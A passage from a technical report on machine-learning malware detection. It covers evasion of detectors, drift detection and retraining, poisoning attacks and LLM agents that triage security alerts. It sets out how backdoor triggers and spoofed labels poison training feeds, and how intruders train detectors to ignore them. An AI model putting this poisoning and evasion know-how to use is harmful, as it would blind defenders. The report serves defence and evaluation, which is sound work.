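A defence may stop existing attacks only because they weren't designed to evade it. In the combined system, for example, the pattern-matching stage stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know the patterns, partly because some of the content copied from harmless programs happened to match them. When the attacker knew the patterns and avoided them, the stage stopped only about 25%. Testing against the first attacker alone would have overestimated the stage's protection against the second.

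SEC-SVM is a version of DREBIN designed to resist evasion by limiting how much weight any one feature can have. This forces an attacker to add many harmless-looking features to disguise a malicious app, rather than just a few. In the experiments by Herzog and colleagues, an attacker who knew the model and chose the best additions still evaded SEC-SVM in 100% of cases, the same rate as for plain DREBIN. Without an attack, SEC-SVM's F1 score was 0.27, lower than DREBIN's 0.31. The limit on weights may still help against an attacker who can make only a few changes, but it does not stop one who can add 100 fragments of code.

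Designing a fair attack on a new defence can take considerable work. The standard method would have recalculated the whole MalSets model for every candidate fragment, which is so slow that a failed attack might have shown only that the attacker ran out of time. Herzog and colleagues therefore developed a shortcut that finds the exact best fragment with about a millionth of the computation. The attack still never succeeded, as the proof implies. When a defence has a proof, testers should put most of their effort into attacks the proof doesn't cover, which for MalSets are those that remove or hide features.

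## Updating detectors without learning from manipulated data

A detector that passes an evasion test this year will still need new training data before long, because both malware and harmless software change. Anyone who can supply some of that data can influence what the detector learns. The SOC or vendor that maintains the detector has to notice when it is out of date, choose new training examples, and keep an attacker's examples from doing harm.

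### Three kinds of drift

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) distinguishes three changes. Here *x* is the detector's input, *y* is the correct label and *p* is probability.

- The inputs change, written *p*(*x*). A company adopts a new video-conferencing product, and its network detector sees a kind of traffic that was absent from the training data. The traffic is harmless but may set off false alarms.
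- The class shares change, *p*(*y*). During a phishing campaign, the share of malicious attachments rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, although each attachment looks much like earlier ones. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% keeps both figures, but its precision rises from 47% to 90% and falls again when the campaign ends.
- The relation between input and label changes, *p*(*y*|*x*). An IT department stops using a remote-control program in March. A record of that program running was harmless in February and probably means an intruder in April.

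New inputs require new training examples, while a change in class shares may require only a different threshold. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, the company also has to remove or relabel old examples, because the labels on the February records are now wrong. This change is the hardest to notice because the records can look exactly as they did before, so no method that examines only inputs can detect it.

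Real drift usually mixes all three. Alam and colleagues point out that they are hard to separate with few samples, which is why security researchers tend to call all drift "concept drift". In their Android data, the models' confidence fell further for malware than for harmless apps, which suggests the malware had changed more.

### Detecting drift without labels

A fall in recall would be the clearest sign of drift, but measuring it requires labels. Alam and colleagues note that automated analysis systems have long queues and that human analysts are even scarcer. Label-free methods instead compare new data with old. Alharbi and Syed propose making this comparison for each week's data, to decide when to reassess the model, and for each file, to decide which verdicts not to trust.

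The simplest weekly comparison uses one feature, such as file size. If 20% of files were larger than 1 MB in a reference month and 45% are this week, the two distributions differ by 25 percentage points at that size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the distance between them as the largest such gap at any size.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many features at once. The software gives every pair of files a similarity between 0 and 1, then calculates

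MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the average within each period is 0.6 and the average between periods is 0.4, the result is 0.4. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To find out whether chance could explain a difference, the software shuffles the files between the two periods many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original.

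Statistical significance is a poor basis for an alarm when there is a lot of data. Alharbi and Syed's weekly batches contain 45,000 files. A gap of only 0.9 percentage points between two batches of that size would be significant at the usual 5% level in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, though it may have no effect on recall. A SOC should base its alarm on the size of the gap, using past weeks in which the detector worked well as a guide.

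A one-class model learns a boundary around most of the data from one period, without labels. If 5% of the files from that period fall outside the boundary and 30% of this week's files do, the data have probably changed. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) use a one-class support vector machine this way and retrain the malware classifier when the ratio of outside to inside files changes by more than a set amount.

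Contrastive methods such as CADE assess individual files. CADE uses the labels of the original training data to arrange files so that those of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. It then measures how far a new file is from the centre of each class, relative to the usual spread of that class. A file ten units from the nearest centre is ordinary if members of the class typically lie eight units away, but unfamiliar if they typically lie within one. CADE also identifies the features that make a file unfamiliar, which gives an analyst a starting point for investigating it.

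### Conformal rejection

Transcend, a framework for malware classifiers, uses a method called conformal evaluation to decide when to withhold a verdict. Its users set aside a calibration set, a group of labelled files that the model did not train on. They give each file a non-conformity score, which is high when the file is unlike others in its class. One simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for that class. The software scores a new file in the same way and calculates its p-value:

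p-value = (calibration files at least as unusual as the new file + 1) / (all calibration files + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration files are at least as unusual as a new file, the new file's p-value is 3/100, or 0.03, because it is among the three most unusual of the 100 files. If nothing had changed since calibration, a new file would rank that high about 3% of the time.

With a rejection limit of 0.05, the software would withhold its verdict on this file and send it to a person. It would also reject about 5% of files even without drift, so the SOC has to include them in its capacity calculation. If the rejected share rises to 15%, the data have probably changed. With 99 calibration files, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so a lower limit would never reject anything.

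*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) explains that Transcend calculates a separate p-value for each class. An ordinary classifier's probabilities for "malicious" and "harmless" have to add up to 100%, so the classifier can assign 99% to one class even when a file is unlike anything in its training data. P-values don't have to add up to 100%, so a file can have p-values of 0.03 for malicious and 0.01 for harmless, which means it fits neither class.

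Conformal rejection finds unfamiliar files, which are not always the ones the model gets wrong. Malware padded with enough harmless content may look like a typical harmless program and get a high p-value. The calibration files also become outdated. Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that theirs come from the end of the training period, when the data may already be drifting.

Kalný and colleagues tested how well several drift signals track a model's accuracy on *EMBER2024*. They trained small decision trees on two-month periods and used changes in the trees' rules as a signal. For models that distinguish one malware family from another, the best of these rule-based signals had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy in the next period, compared with 0.23 for the share of files rejected by Transcendent, Transcend's successor. Neither was consistently better. For one pair of families,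 the correlation was 0.85 for Transcendent and 0.36 for the rule-based signal.

The results were less useful for telling malware from harmless files, a task closer to what a SOC needs. One rule-based signal had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. Each figure also comes from very few data points, because *EMBER2024* covers only 64 weeks, or about seven two-month periods. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to label a sample of recent files and measure recall, but it can't replace that measurement.

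### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

Many teams retrain at fixed intervals. This is simple, but it wastes effort in quiet periods and may come too late after a sudden change. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared scheduled retraining with retraining only when a drift signal appears, using 23,190 Android malware samples from five families, sorted by date into batches of 50.

| Strategy | Accuracy of a neural network | Retraining avoided |
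|---|---|---|
| Train once, on the first batch | 82.5% | All |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Retrain when the one-class model signals drift | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Retrain when MMD signals drift | 93.8% | About 69% |

Retraining on a signal lowered accuracy by two or three points and cut the work by roughly two-thirds, including the labelling of the batches it skipped. A company can't expect the same figures. The models only had to tell malware families apart, and the data contained no harmless apps. With scheduled retraining, each model trained on the first 30 files of a batch and was tested on the other 20, as if labels arrived at once. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the models on the test files, and they describe the result as an upper bound on performance. Some of the dates must be wrong, since one family's samples start in January 2005, more than three years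 before the first Android phone went on sale.

All the strategies shared most of these advantages, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages. A sensible compromise is to retrain on a schedule, say every three months, or sooner if there is a drift signal.

### Choosing which files to label

Labelling files often costs more than computing time. With active selection, software picks the new files whose labels should improve the model most, and analysts label only those. With self-training, the model labels the files it is most confident about and is then retrained on its own labels.

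Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared both approaches on 1.5 million Windows files from the 2017 and 2018 versions of *EMBER* and on 212,500 Android apps. They updated the Windows models monthly and the Android models quarterly. The table gives a random forest's average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| New files used for retraining | Windows | Android |
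|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| 1%, chosen at random and labelled by analysts | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| 1%, the most uncertain | 59.4% | 72.5% |
| 1%, uncertain and different from one another | 69.0% | 74.4% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| 10%, the most uncertain | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| 10%, uncertain and different from one another | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| 10%, with the model's own labels | 52.1% | 71.8% |
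| 80%, with the model's own labels | 48.1% | 67.9% |
| All, labelled by analysts | 86.7% | 83.1% |

With 10% of the labels, active selection came within about one point of full labelling on Windows and within three on Android. Labelling 10% is still a lot of work, although Minnei and colleagues describe it as a 90% reduction. The Windows data average roughly 60,000 files a month, so analysts would have to label about 200 a day. The twelve analysts in the capacity example can review 216 alerts a day in total, so they would have almost no time for anything else.

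A budget of 1%, or about 20 files a day, is more realistic for a SOC. At that level, choosing only the most uncertain Windows files worked less well than choosing at random, probably because a small batch of odd files doesn't represent the whole. Choosing files that were both uncertain and different from one another worked best. The Android figures are less certain because the paper gives overlapping dates for training and test data, which is either a misprint or a breach of time-ordered evaluation.

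Security is another reason for a SOC to use part of any labelling budget on randomly chosen files. If the budget were reserved for files the model is uncertain about, an attacker could use it up by submitting many borderline files, and malware that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence would never be selected.

### Training on the model's own labels

Self-training alone did worse than no retraining in every row above. If the model misclassifies a new malware family as harmless, retraining on that label makes it more confident in the error. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker. Minnei and colleagues found that self-training helped only when added to active selection, and mainly when analysts labelled less than 2% of the files.

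Alam and colleagues got better results with a more careful method, ADAPT, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each class and adjusts both every month. It accepts its own "harmless" labels only at a confidence of about 96% to 98%, but accepts "malicious" ones at about 63% to 70%. It also trains on slightly altered and blended examples, which makes the model less overconfident. ADAPT improved the F1 score of gradient-boosted trees on each of five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF files. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.57 on the hardest Android dataset and from 0.923 to 0.935 on *EMBER*.

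The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Minnei and colleagues used a random forest on *EMBER*, and ADAPT made no difference with that model and dataset either (0.863 before and 0.862 after). Alam and colleagues also tried 200 combinations of settings for each method on most datasets, using labelled data from later months, which a SOC may not have. Less careful self-training can fail badly, and one of the older methods Alam and colleagues tested ended up flagging 92% of harmless files on *EMBER*.

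Even a few labels seem to help more than self-training. When analysts labelled the 50 most uncertain apps each month, about 4% of the total, the F1 score on the hardest Android dataset was 0.813. Labelling 50 random apps gave 0.625, and adding ADAPT to the uncertain ones raised the score only to 0.817. The size of the gain is doubtful, though, because the same type of model scored only 0.683 in another test, where it was retrained on the correct label of every app. Fifty labels a month are unlikely to help more than all of them, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

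ADAPT's lower limit for malware rests on the argument that developers of harmless apps have no reason to evade a detector. This is true of honest developers, but an attacker may want harmless programs to look malicious. Alam and colleagues say that defending self-training against targeted poisoning is an open problem.

### Poisoning through shared malware feeds

Vendors and researchers collect many of their training files from shared services such as VirusTotal, which accept submissions from outsiders. An attacker can therefore put files into a training set without breaking into any system.

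Severi and colleagues studied this route in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), which attacked classifiers for Windows, Android and PDF files. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify any file containing a particular trigger. Here the trigger is an unusual combination of feature values, chosen with explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a verdict. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs, which reach the feed with correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. A model that trains on these programs learns that the trigger is a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then adds it to malware so that the model misclassifies it.

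*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) later described a selective backdoor meant to protect only the attacker's own malware. It is harder to find because a defender who tests a suspected trigger on other malware may see nothing wrong.

Recent attacks manipulate the labels instead. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes label spoofing, which exploits many antivirus products' use of specific strings or code patterns to identify malware. If an attacker adds such a pattern to a harmless app, antivirus products may report it as malware, and a detector trained on their verdicts learns a false label. The attacker may want the detector to raise false alarms about a competitor's software. The paper also lists financial losses for antivirus vendors as a possible harm.

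*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that makes small changes to a file, which alter the antivirus verdict but leave the features seen by a machine-learning detector almost the same. The attack can cause malware to be labelled as harmless in the training data, or harmless software as malicious. After training on the poisoned files, the detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the files the attacker had chosen as targets. The poisoned files made up only 0.06% of the training data for each target, or 600 in a set of a million.

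Such a small number of files can be enough because they only have to outweigh the other examples that resemble the target. If 600 training files share a rare combination of features and are all labelled "harmless", the other 999,400 may contain little evidence against that label. Overall accuracy can stay about the same, so a vendor that checks only accuracy would probably miss the attack. The 92% figure applies to detectors trained on antivirus verdicts. A vendor whose own analysts label part of the data may be less exposed, so customers have reason to ask where the labels come from.

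### Poisoning through analyst feedback

Some detectors also learn from analysts' decisions. If analysts keep dismissing a certain kind of alert, the software gives similar events a lower score. This helps reduce benign triggers, but an intruder can exploit it. For example, an intruder who controls an administrator's account could repeat a harmless-looking scan every night until the analysts have dismissed it twenty times. The detector may then ignore the same account when the intruder uses it to scan for machines to attack.

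Analysts' honest mistakes also end up in the training data. If the twelve analysts in the capacity example were right about 83% of alerts, like those in the field study, they would add about 37 wrong labels a day. Closing alerts in bulk is worse, because the software may record hundreds of unread alerts as harmless. Feedback covers only events that the detector flagged, so it can't correct for attacks the detector missed.

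The SOC should record whether an analyst investigated an alert or closed it without investigating, and train detectors only on investigated alerts. Any rule that suppresses future alerts should apply to a named machine, account and program, and expire after a few months. A second analyst should approve any such rule for an administrator account.

### A baseline that follows the attacker

User-behaviour models and network detectors often update their idea of normal activity every day. Suppose a detector calculates its baseline for a server's uploads as

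new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's uploads

and raises an alert when the day's uploads exceed 150% of the baseline. An intruder who keeps uploads just below the limit changes the baseline to 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05 times its old value. It therefore grows by about 5% a day, and since 1.05^47 is about 9.9, it grows tenfold in about 47 days.

| Day | Baseline | Alert limit | What a second check would show |
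|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 GB | 3.0 GB | Nothing unusual |
| 2 | 2.2 GB | 3.3 GB | Growth has passed a cap of 10% a month |
| 9 | 3.1 GB | 4.7 GB | Baseline is above 150% of the frozen reference |
| 30 | 8.6 GB | 13.0 GB | Baseline is more than four times the reference |
| 47 | 19.8 GB | 29.7 GB | Baseline is almost ten times the reference |

If the server's legitimate uploads stay at 2 GB a day, the intruder can steal about 440 GB in those 47 days without triggering an alert. A baseline fixed at 2 GB would limit the theft to 47 GB.

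A frozen reference is a copy of the baseline from a period that staff have checked. The detector keeps using the moving baseline for daily alerts, but a second rule compares the two. In the example, this rule would raise an alert on day 9. A cap on the baseline's growth works sooner, because if the baseline may rise by no more than 10% a month without approval, it reaches the cap on day 2 and stops rising. Even an intruder who stayed just within the cap would need two years to raise the baseline tenfold.

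Both checks will also react to legitimate growth, such as a new backup system. Someone then has to find the cause and approve a new reference, which is manageable for a few important servers but too much work for every account in a large company. For ordinary accounts, the software can instead compare each one with similar accounts. The reference period also needs care, because a reference taken from the latest month could already contain an unnoticed attack, as at the US agency.

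Drift detection has the same weakness. The MMD test used by Berruz Chungata and colleagues compares each batch with the one before it, so a series of small steps might never trigger it. Alharbi and Syed compare every week with a fixed period from before the test, which would reveal the accumulated change.

### Fast updates and careful vetting

Waiting before training on new data gives antivirus vendors time to correct their verdicts and a SOC time to discover an intrusion in its own records. But it also leaves the detector out of date for longer. For example, a vendor that waited 90 days would never have training data from the last three months.

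The effect of delaying updates depends on the detector. The standard *EMBER2024* classifier performed well over three months, but averages can hide poor results on individual malware families. Kalný and colleagues found that accuracy on one family, wacatac, fell to 60% in the middle of the year, while it stayed around 98% for four others. Delay matters more for Android detectors, which lose accuracy faster. Alharbi and Syed cite a study in which an Android classifier's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

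A company can avoid much of the conflict by responding to new threats outside the model. On the first day of a new malware campaign, it can block the known files by their hashes and write a rule for the behaviour they share. If a hash is wrong, it affects only one file, and staff can remove the hash from the blocklist within a minute. A bad training example can affect verdicts on files nobody has seen yet, and removing its influence usually means retraining the model.

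When the model itself has to change quickly, a small set of labels from the company's own analysts is safer than a large set from a feed. An analyst who runs a file and watches what it does is harder to deceive than an antivirus product that looks for a pattern. Active selection keeps the number of files analysts have to examine manageable.

### An update procedure in five steps

1. Record the provenance of every training example. The record should include the file's hash, where it came from, when it first appeared, and who or what assigned the label. If a source later proves unreliable, the company can find and remove everything it supplied.
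2. Delay admission. New examples wait for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then get a second label check. If the label has changed, or if an analyst and the antivirus products disagree, someone should review the example. The company should also limit the share of training data from any one source. This stops crude flooding, but 600 files spread over many accounts would stay below most limits.
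3. Test the new version on a fixed regression set that never enters the training data. It should contain the recorded attack simulations, older malware that still matters, ordinary files from the company's own machines, and the programs that have caused false alarms before. Older malware is important because a model can forget it while learning from new examples. The company should decide in advance how much recall it is willing to lose and keep the false-positive rate within what its analysts can handle.
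4. Release the new version in stages, for instance to 1% of computers, then 10%, then all. In the capacity example, 1% of the network produces 100,000 events a day, which means two false alarms a day at a rate of 0.002%. If the new version doubles that rate, the SOC will see about 28 false alarms in the first week instead of 14. The first group should include different kinds of machines, since a problem with accounting software won't appear on developers' laptops.
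5. Prepare to roll back. The company should keep the previous version together with its threshold and settings, name the person who can order its return, and write down what would justify that, such as a missed attack from the regression set. It should practise the switch before it needs it.

The regression set is good at finding updates that went wrong by accident but much weaker against targeted poisoning, because it is unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger or the file the attacker wants to get through. Another check is to train a second model without the least trusted source and compare the two models' verdicts on recent files. If a group of similar files is judged harmless only by the model trained with that source, an analyst should examine the files and the source. This takes twice the computing time and can still miss a trigger that does not yet appear in any recent file.

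Most companies can't carry out the first two steps for a commercial product, because the vendor controls the training data. They can ask how long the vendor holds new samples, how it labels them and whether it can remove a source. They can do the remaining steps themselves only if the product lets them postpone an update and return to an earlier version, so it is worth settling this before signing the contract.

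Rolling back to last month's version does not help if the poisoned data arrived six months ago. The provenance record shows which version first included that data, and the company needs to return to the version before it or retrain without the data. It also has to roll back any baselines and suppression rules that the detector learned in the meantime, since these can carry the attacker's influence into the older model.

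## Testing whether a language model investigates alerts reliably

A detector scores the data it receives, but a triage agent also chooses which data to look at. It can dismiss a real attack even when the logs are complete and intact, because its searches miss the relevant records. Recall and the false-positive rate show how often its verdicts are wrong, but a SOC also has to examine its searches to find out why.

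### The investigation loop

Suppose a SIEM raises an alert because a web server has rejected several malformed requests from one address. The agent consists of a language model and a program that runs searches for it, and they work in a loop:

1. The program gives the model the alert, a set of instructions and a list of the searches it may request.
2. The model requests a search, for instance for everything that address did in the surrounding ten minutes.
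3. The program runs the search in the SIEM and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model either requests another search or ends the investigation by dismissing or escalating the alert, with a written reason.

If the search returns 300 requests for pages that don't exist, someone is probably scanning the server for weaknesses. An empty result is harder to interpret. The address may have done nothing else, but the model may also have searched the wrong field, used local time when the SIEM stores times in UTC, or searched before the server's logs arrived.

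### Five methods on the same 1,247 alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this loop with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed recorded logs from a public research dataset through a live SIEM, which raised alerts as it would on a working network. The agent received one alert at a time and had to search for all other evidence. The sample contained 1,247 alerts from a four-day scenario, of which 225 belonged to an attack and 1,022 were harmless. They tested five common methods of organising a model's reasoning, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

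| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | About half |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | About half |
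| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises the verdict | 70.2% |

All five methods dismissed too many alerts. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts, but the methods escalated only 8.5% to 14% of all alerts. Extra computation didn't help: Direct-Prompt missed the fewest attacks and used about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per alert, while Chain-of-Verification missed the most and used about 33,000. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a newer model might miss fewer attacks with the same methods.

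### Why the agents dismissed attacks

Searches that returned no records explain part of the problem. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but only 30.3% when at least one returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80% and 27.6%. Across all five methods, 1,148 dismissals followed investigations that found no records, and 211 of those alerts (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up almost exactly the same share of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after empty searches was about as likely to be harmless as one picked from the sample at random.

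Empty searches may not have caused all of these errors, since an attack that leaves few traces is also harder to recognise. Tsegai and colleagues point out that finding records changed the dismissal rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. This is a weak comparison, because the methods dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway. Also, only about a third of the 602 misses followed empty searches. In the other 391, the agent found at least one record and still dismissed the attack.

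Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 wrong. Most of these changes turned dismissals into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record and had usually just reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification erred in the opposite direction. It corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

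The agents also gathered no more evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may never be checked again. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Self-Consistency, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification also found less evidence before a dismissal, while Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

The five methods often missed different attacks, so a SOC could run all of them and have analysts review every alert that at least one method escalated. This would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but analysts would also receive 143 harmless alerts, and the share of all alerts they review would rise to 27%.

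### Separating investigation, challenge and judgement

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among four components. The components share a ledger of evidence and can add entries to it but not change existing ones.

- The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing entries in the ledger. It has up to five searches per round.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software without a language model, and it records whether a search returned records, returned nothing or failed.
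- The Adversary checks the proposed verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can report a contradiction or name evidence that is missing.
- The Judge makes the final decision or orders another round, up to a maximum of three. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

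In one case, the Strategist found seven successful log-ins to a mail account within three minutes and concluded, with 95% confidence, that an intruder was using a script. The Adversary replied that all seven came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, which is how a mail program behaves when it reconnects. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 harmless ones. Analysts would have received 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, nearly all of them real. AIDA averaged 2.8 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.9 before escalating one. It took about 13 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents, compared with less than 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

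In the earlier capacity example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced 10,000 false alarms and 9 real alerts a day. With these rates, AIDA would pass on about 117 of the false alarms and almost all the real alerts, well within the 216 alerts that the analysts can review. It would cost roughly $1,100 a day. But the company can expect these results only if the rates hold on its own network, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

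### Testing AIDA's result

Two reconnaissance activities produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample. A search for hidden directories on a web server produced 126, and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, produced 94. AIDA caught 217 of these 220 alerts but only one of the other five. It missed all three from a scan for network services and one of the two raised when the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they include alerts from the most serious stage of the attack.

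A simple filter would have outperformed AIDA on this sample. Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from these two rules and dismissing all others would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. This filter would do badly on most live networks, where broken links and faulty programs also cause rejected requests. The sample contained no such harmless alerts, so it doesn't test whether AIDA can tell them apart from alerts caused by a scan.

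The separate roles also explain less of the improvement than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one but increased token use more than fivefold. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert. So the fall in missed attacks must have come from the Strategist.

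One likely reason is the Strategist's instructions, which include advice that in reconnaissance the alert itself is often the only sign of an attack, and that empty searches don't show that an alert is harmless. The advice is sensible, but it also suits a sample in which nearly all the attacks are reconnaissance. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, and they don't report testing the five original methods with the same advice.

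A second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, gave somewhat reassuring results. Only 6% of its 337 alerts were attacks, and AIDA, with unchanged instructions, caught 19 of the 20 attacks and raised two false alarms. However, one miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence, even if all 20 attacks were independent. In the missed case, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge upheld the dismissal because they had the same incomplete evidence.

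Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the vendor Fluency Security, tested CORTEX, a system with a similar division of roles. They used investigation records from working SOCs, which are more realistic than a replayed simulation. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, CORTEX raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the reported false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. However, the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. If 14.2% is the share of harmless alerts that CORTEX escalates, the analysts in the capacity example would receive about 1,420 false alarms a day, more than six times what they can handle.

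### Structured searches in the Oslo study

A SOC can also limit the model's choices by giving it a menu of prepared searches, as Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) did in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, invented an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". They paired it with 30 minutes of web-server logs, taken either from an attack that included password guessing or from a quiet period.

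The model first received a summary of the network alerts from that half hour. It could choose up to four prepared queries and write one of its own, and it had to search the text logs for keywords. The same model then summarised the results and either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or triggered one more round of searches. Each of four models ran 100 times on each set of logs.

| Model | Attack judged malicious | Attack judged benign | Quiet period left uncertain |
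|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 14% |

When the models could run searches, they recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average. With only the alert and the summary, they never recognised it. But most of those failures were verdicts of "uncertain", which a SOC would normally send to an analyst. Only Gemma, which judged every case benign, and Qwen, which judged the attack benign in 35% of attack runs, would often have caused a SOC to miss it. The searches therefore made the verdicts far more useful, but the rise from zero to 93% overstates how many missed attacks they would have prevented.

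GPT-5-mini never gave a wrong verdict, but it marked every harmless alert as uncertain, even after requesting a second round of searches in 98% of the runs on those alerts. It would therefore have saved analysts no work on harmless alerts. An acceptance test should count uncertain verdicts as alerts that an analyst has to review.

The 100 runs per model show how consistent the models were on one attack and one quiet period, but they provide little evidence about how the models would perform on other attacks. Eilertsen and colleagues also listed the signs of password guessing in the instructions and suggested "failure" as a search term, which made this attack easier to find.

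### What other benchmarks measure

Vendors may quote scores from other benchmarks, which test different parts of an analyst's work. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with multiple-choice questions about reports on malware and attackers. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no others. Models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly. On the questions about attackers, they scored 43% to 53% when they read the reports as images, and 5 to 10 points higher when they received the text. Because each question comes with the relevant report, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model could find that evidence itself.

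*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an agent can search security logs. The logs come from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company's cloud systems and are stored in 57 database tables. The agent has to answer questions such as which account an attacker used, without being told how the tables are organised. It receives 1 point for a correct answer and part of a point for finding intermediate evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293.

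Models whose queries ran successfully more often also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.86. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert logs and left only the raw records, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 in a test with fewer steps. An agent may therefore do worse on an attack that the existing detectors have missed. The benchmark's questions all concern real attacks, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would escalate harmless activity.

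Language models that answer most questions about an incident correctly often fail to complete the whole investigation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, a benchmark of 25 incidents with 229 questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, but got every question right in only 8 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and completed 5. With about nine questions per incident, an agent with an independent 82% chance of answering each correctly would complete only about 16% of incidents. The actual errors clustered, because failing to extract a file early on could make several later answers wrong.

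SIABench also includes 135 alerts to classify as true or false. Jajodia and colleagues report strong overall results on this task, but the agent receives the relevant network recording with each alert. Like the questions in *CyberSOCEval*, the task therefore omits the step at which the agents in ALERT-BENCH often failed.

The newest models in these three sets of results date from late 2025. Frontier models released in 2026 would probably score higher, since the newer models tested scored well above GPT-4o. But a company couldn't predict from a higher score on these questions how often the agent would dismiss attacks on its own network.

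### Acceptance tests for a triage agent

The company can test how reliably the model investigates alerts by using the simulated attacks it recorded earlier, mixed with ordinary alerts that analysts have investigated. It should include harmless alerts from the same detection rules as the attacks, so that filtering by rule can't separate the two. The main results are the share of attacks the model dismisses and the number of alerts it sends to analysts each day.

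A vendor may instead quote the share of dismissals that were correct, which was 99.3% for AIDA. Like accuracy, this figure can be high simply because attacks are rare.

#### Repeated runs

The same agent can investigate the same alert differently each time. Jajodia and colleagues ran two models three times with settings meant to make the output repeatable, but the scores still varied. The agents used different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the outcome.

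If an agent dismisses a particular attack in 10% of runs, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. Running every alert 29 times would be expensive, so the company might run each alert five times and add more runs only for serious attacks. It should report the share of runs that dismissed each attack, and avoid counting repeated runs as additional attacks.

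#### Faults in the evidence

The company should then rerun the same alerts on a copy of the SIEM with faults added. Earlier tests did this for detectors, but an agent could notice a fault and respond to it.

| Fault | How to create it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logs | Remove one server's records | Reports the gap and escalates if the verdict depends on it |
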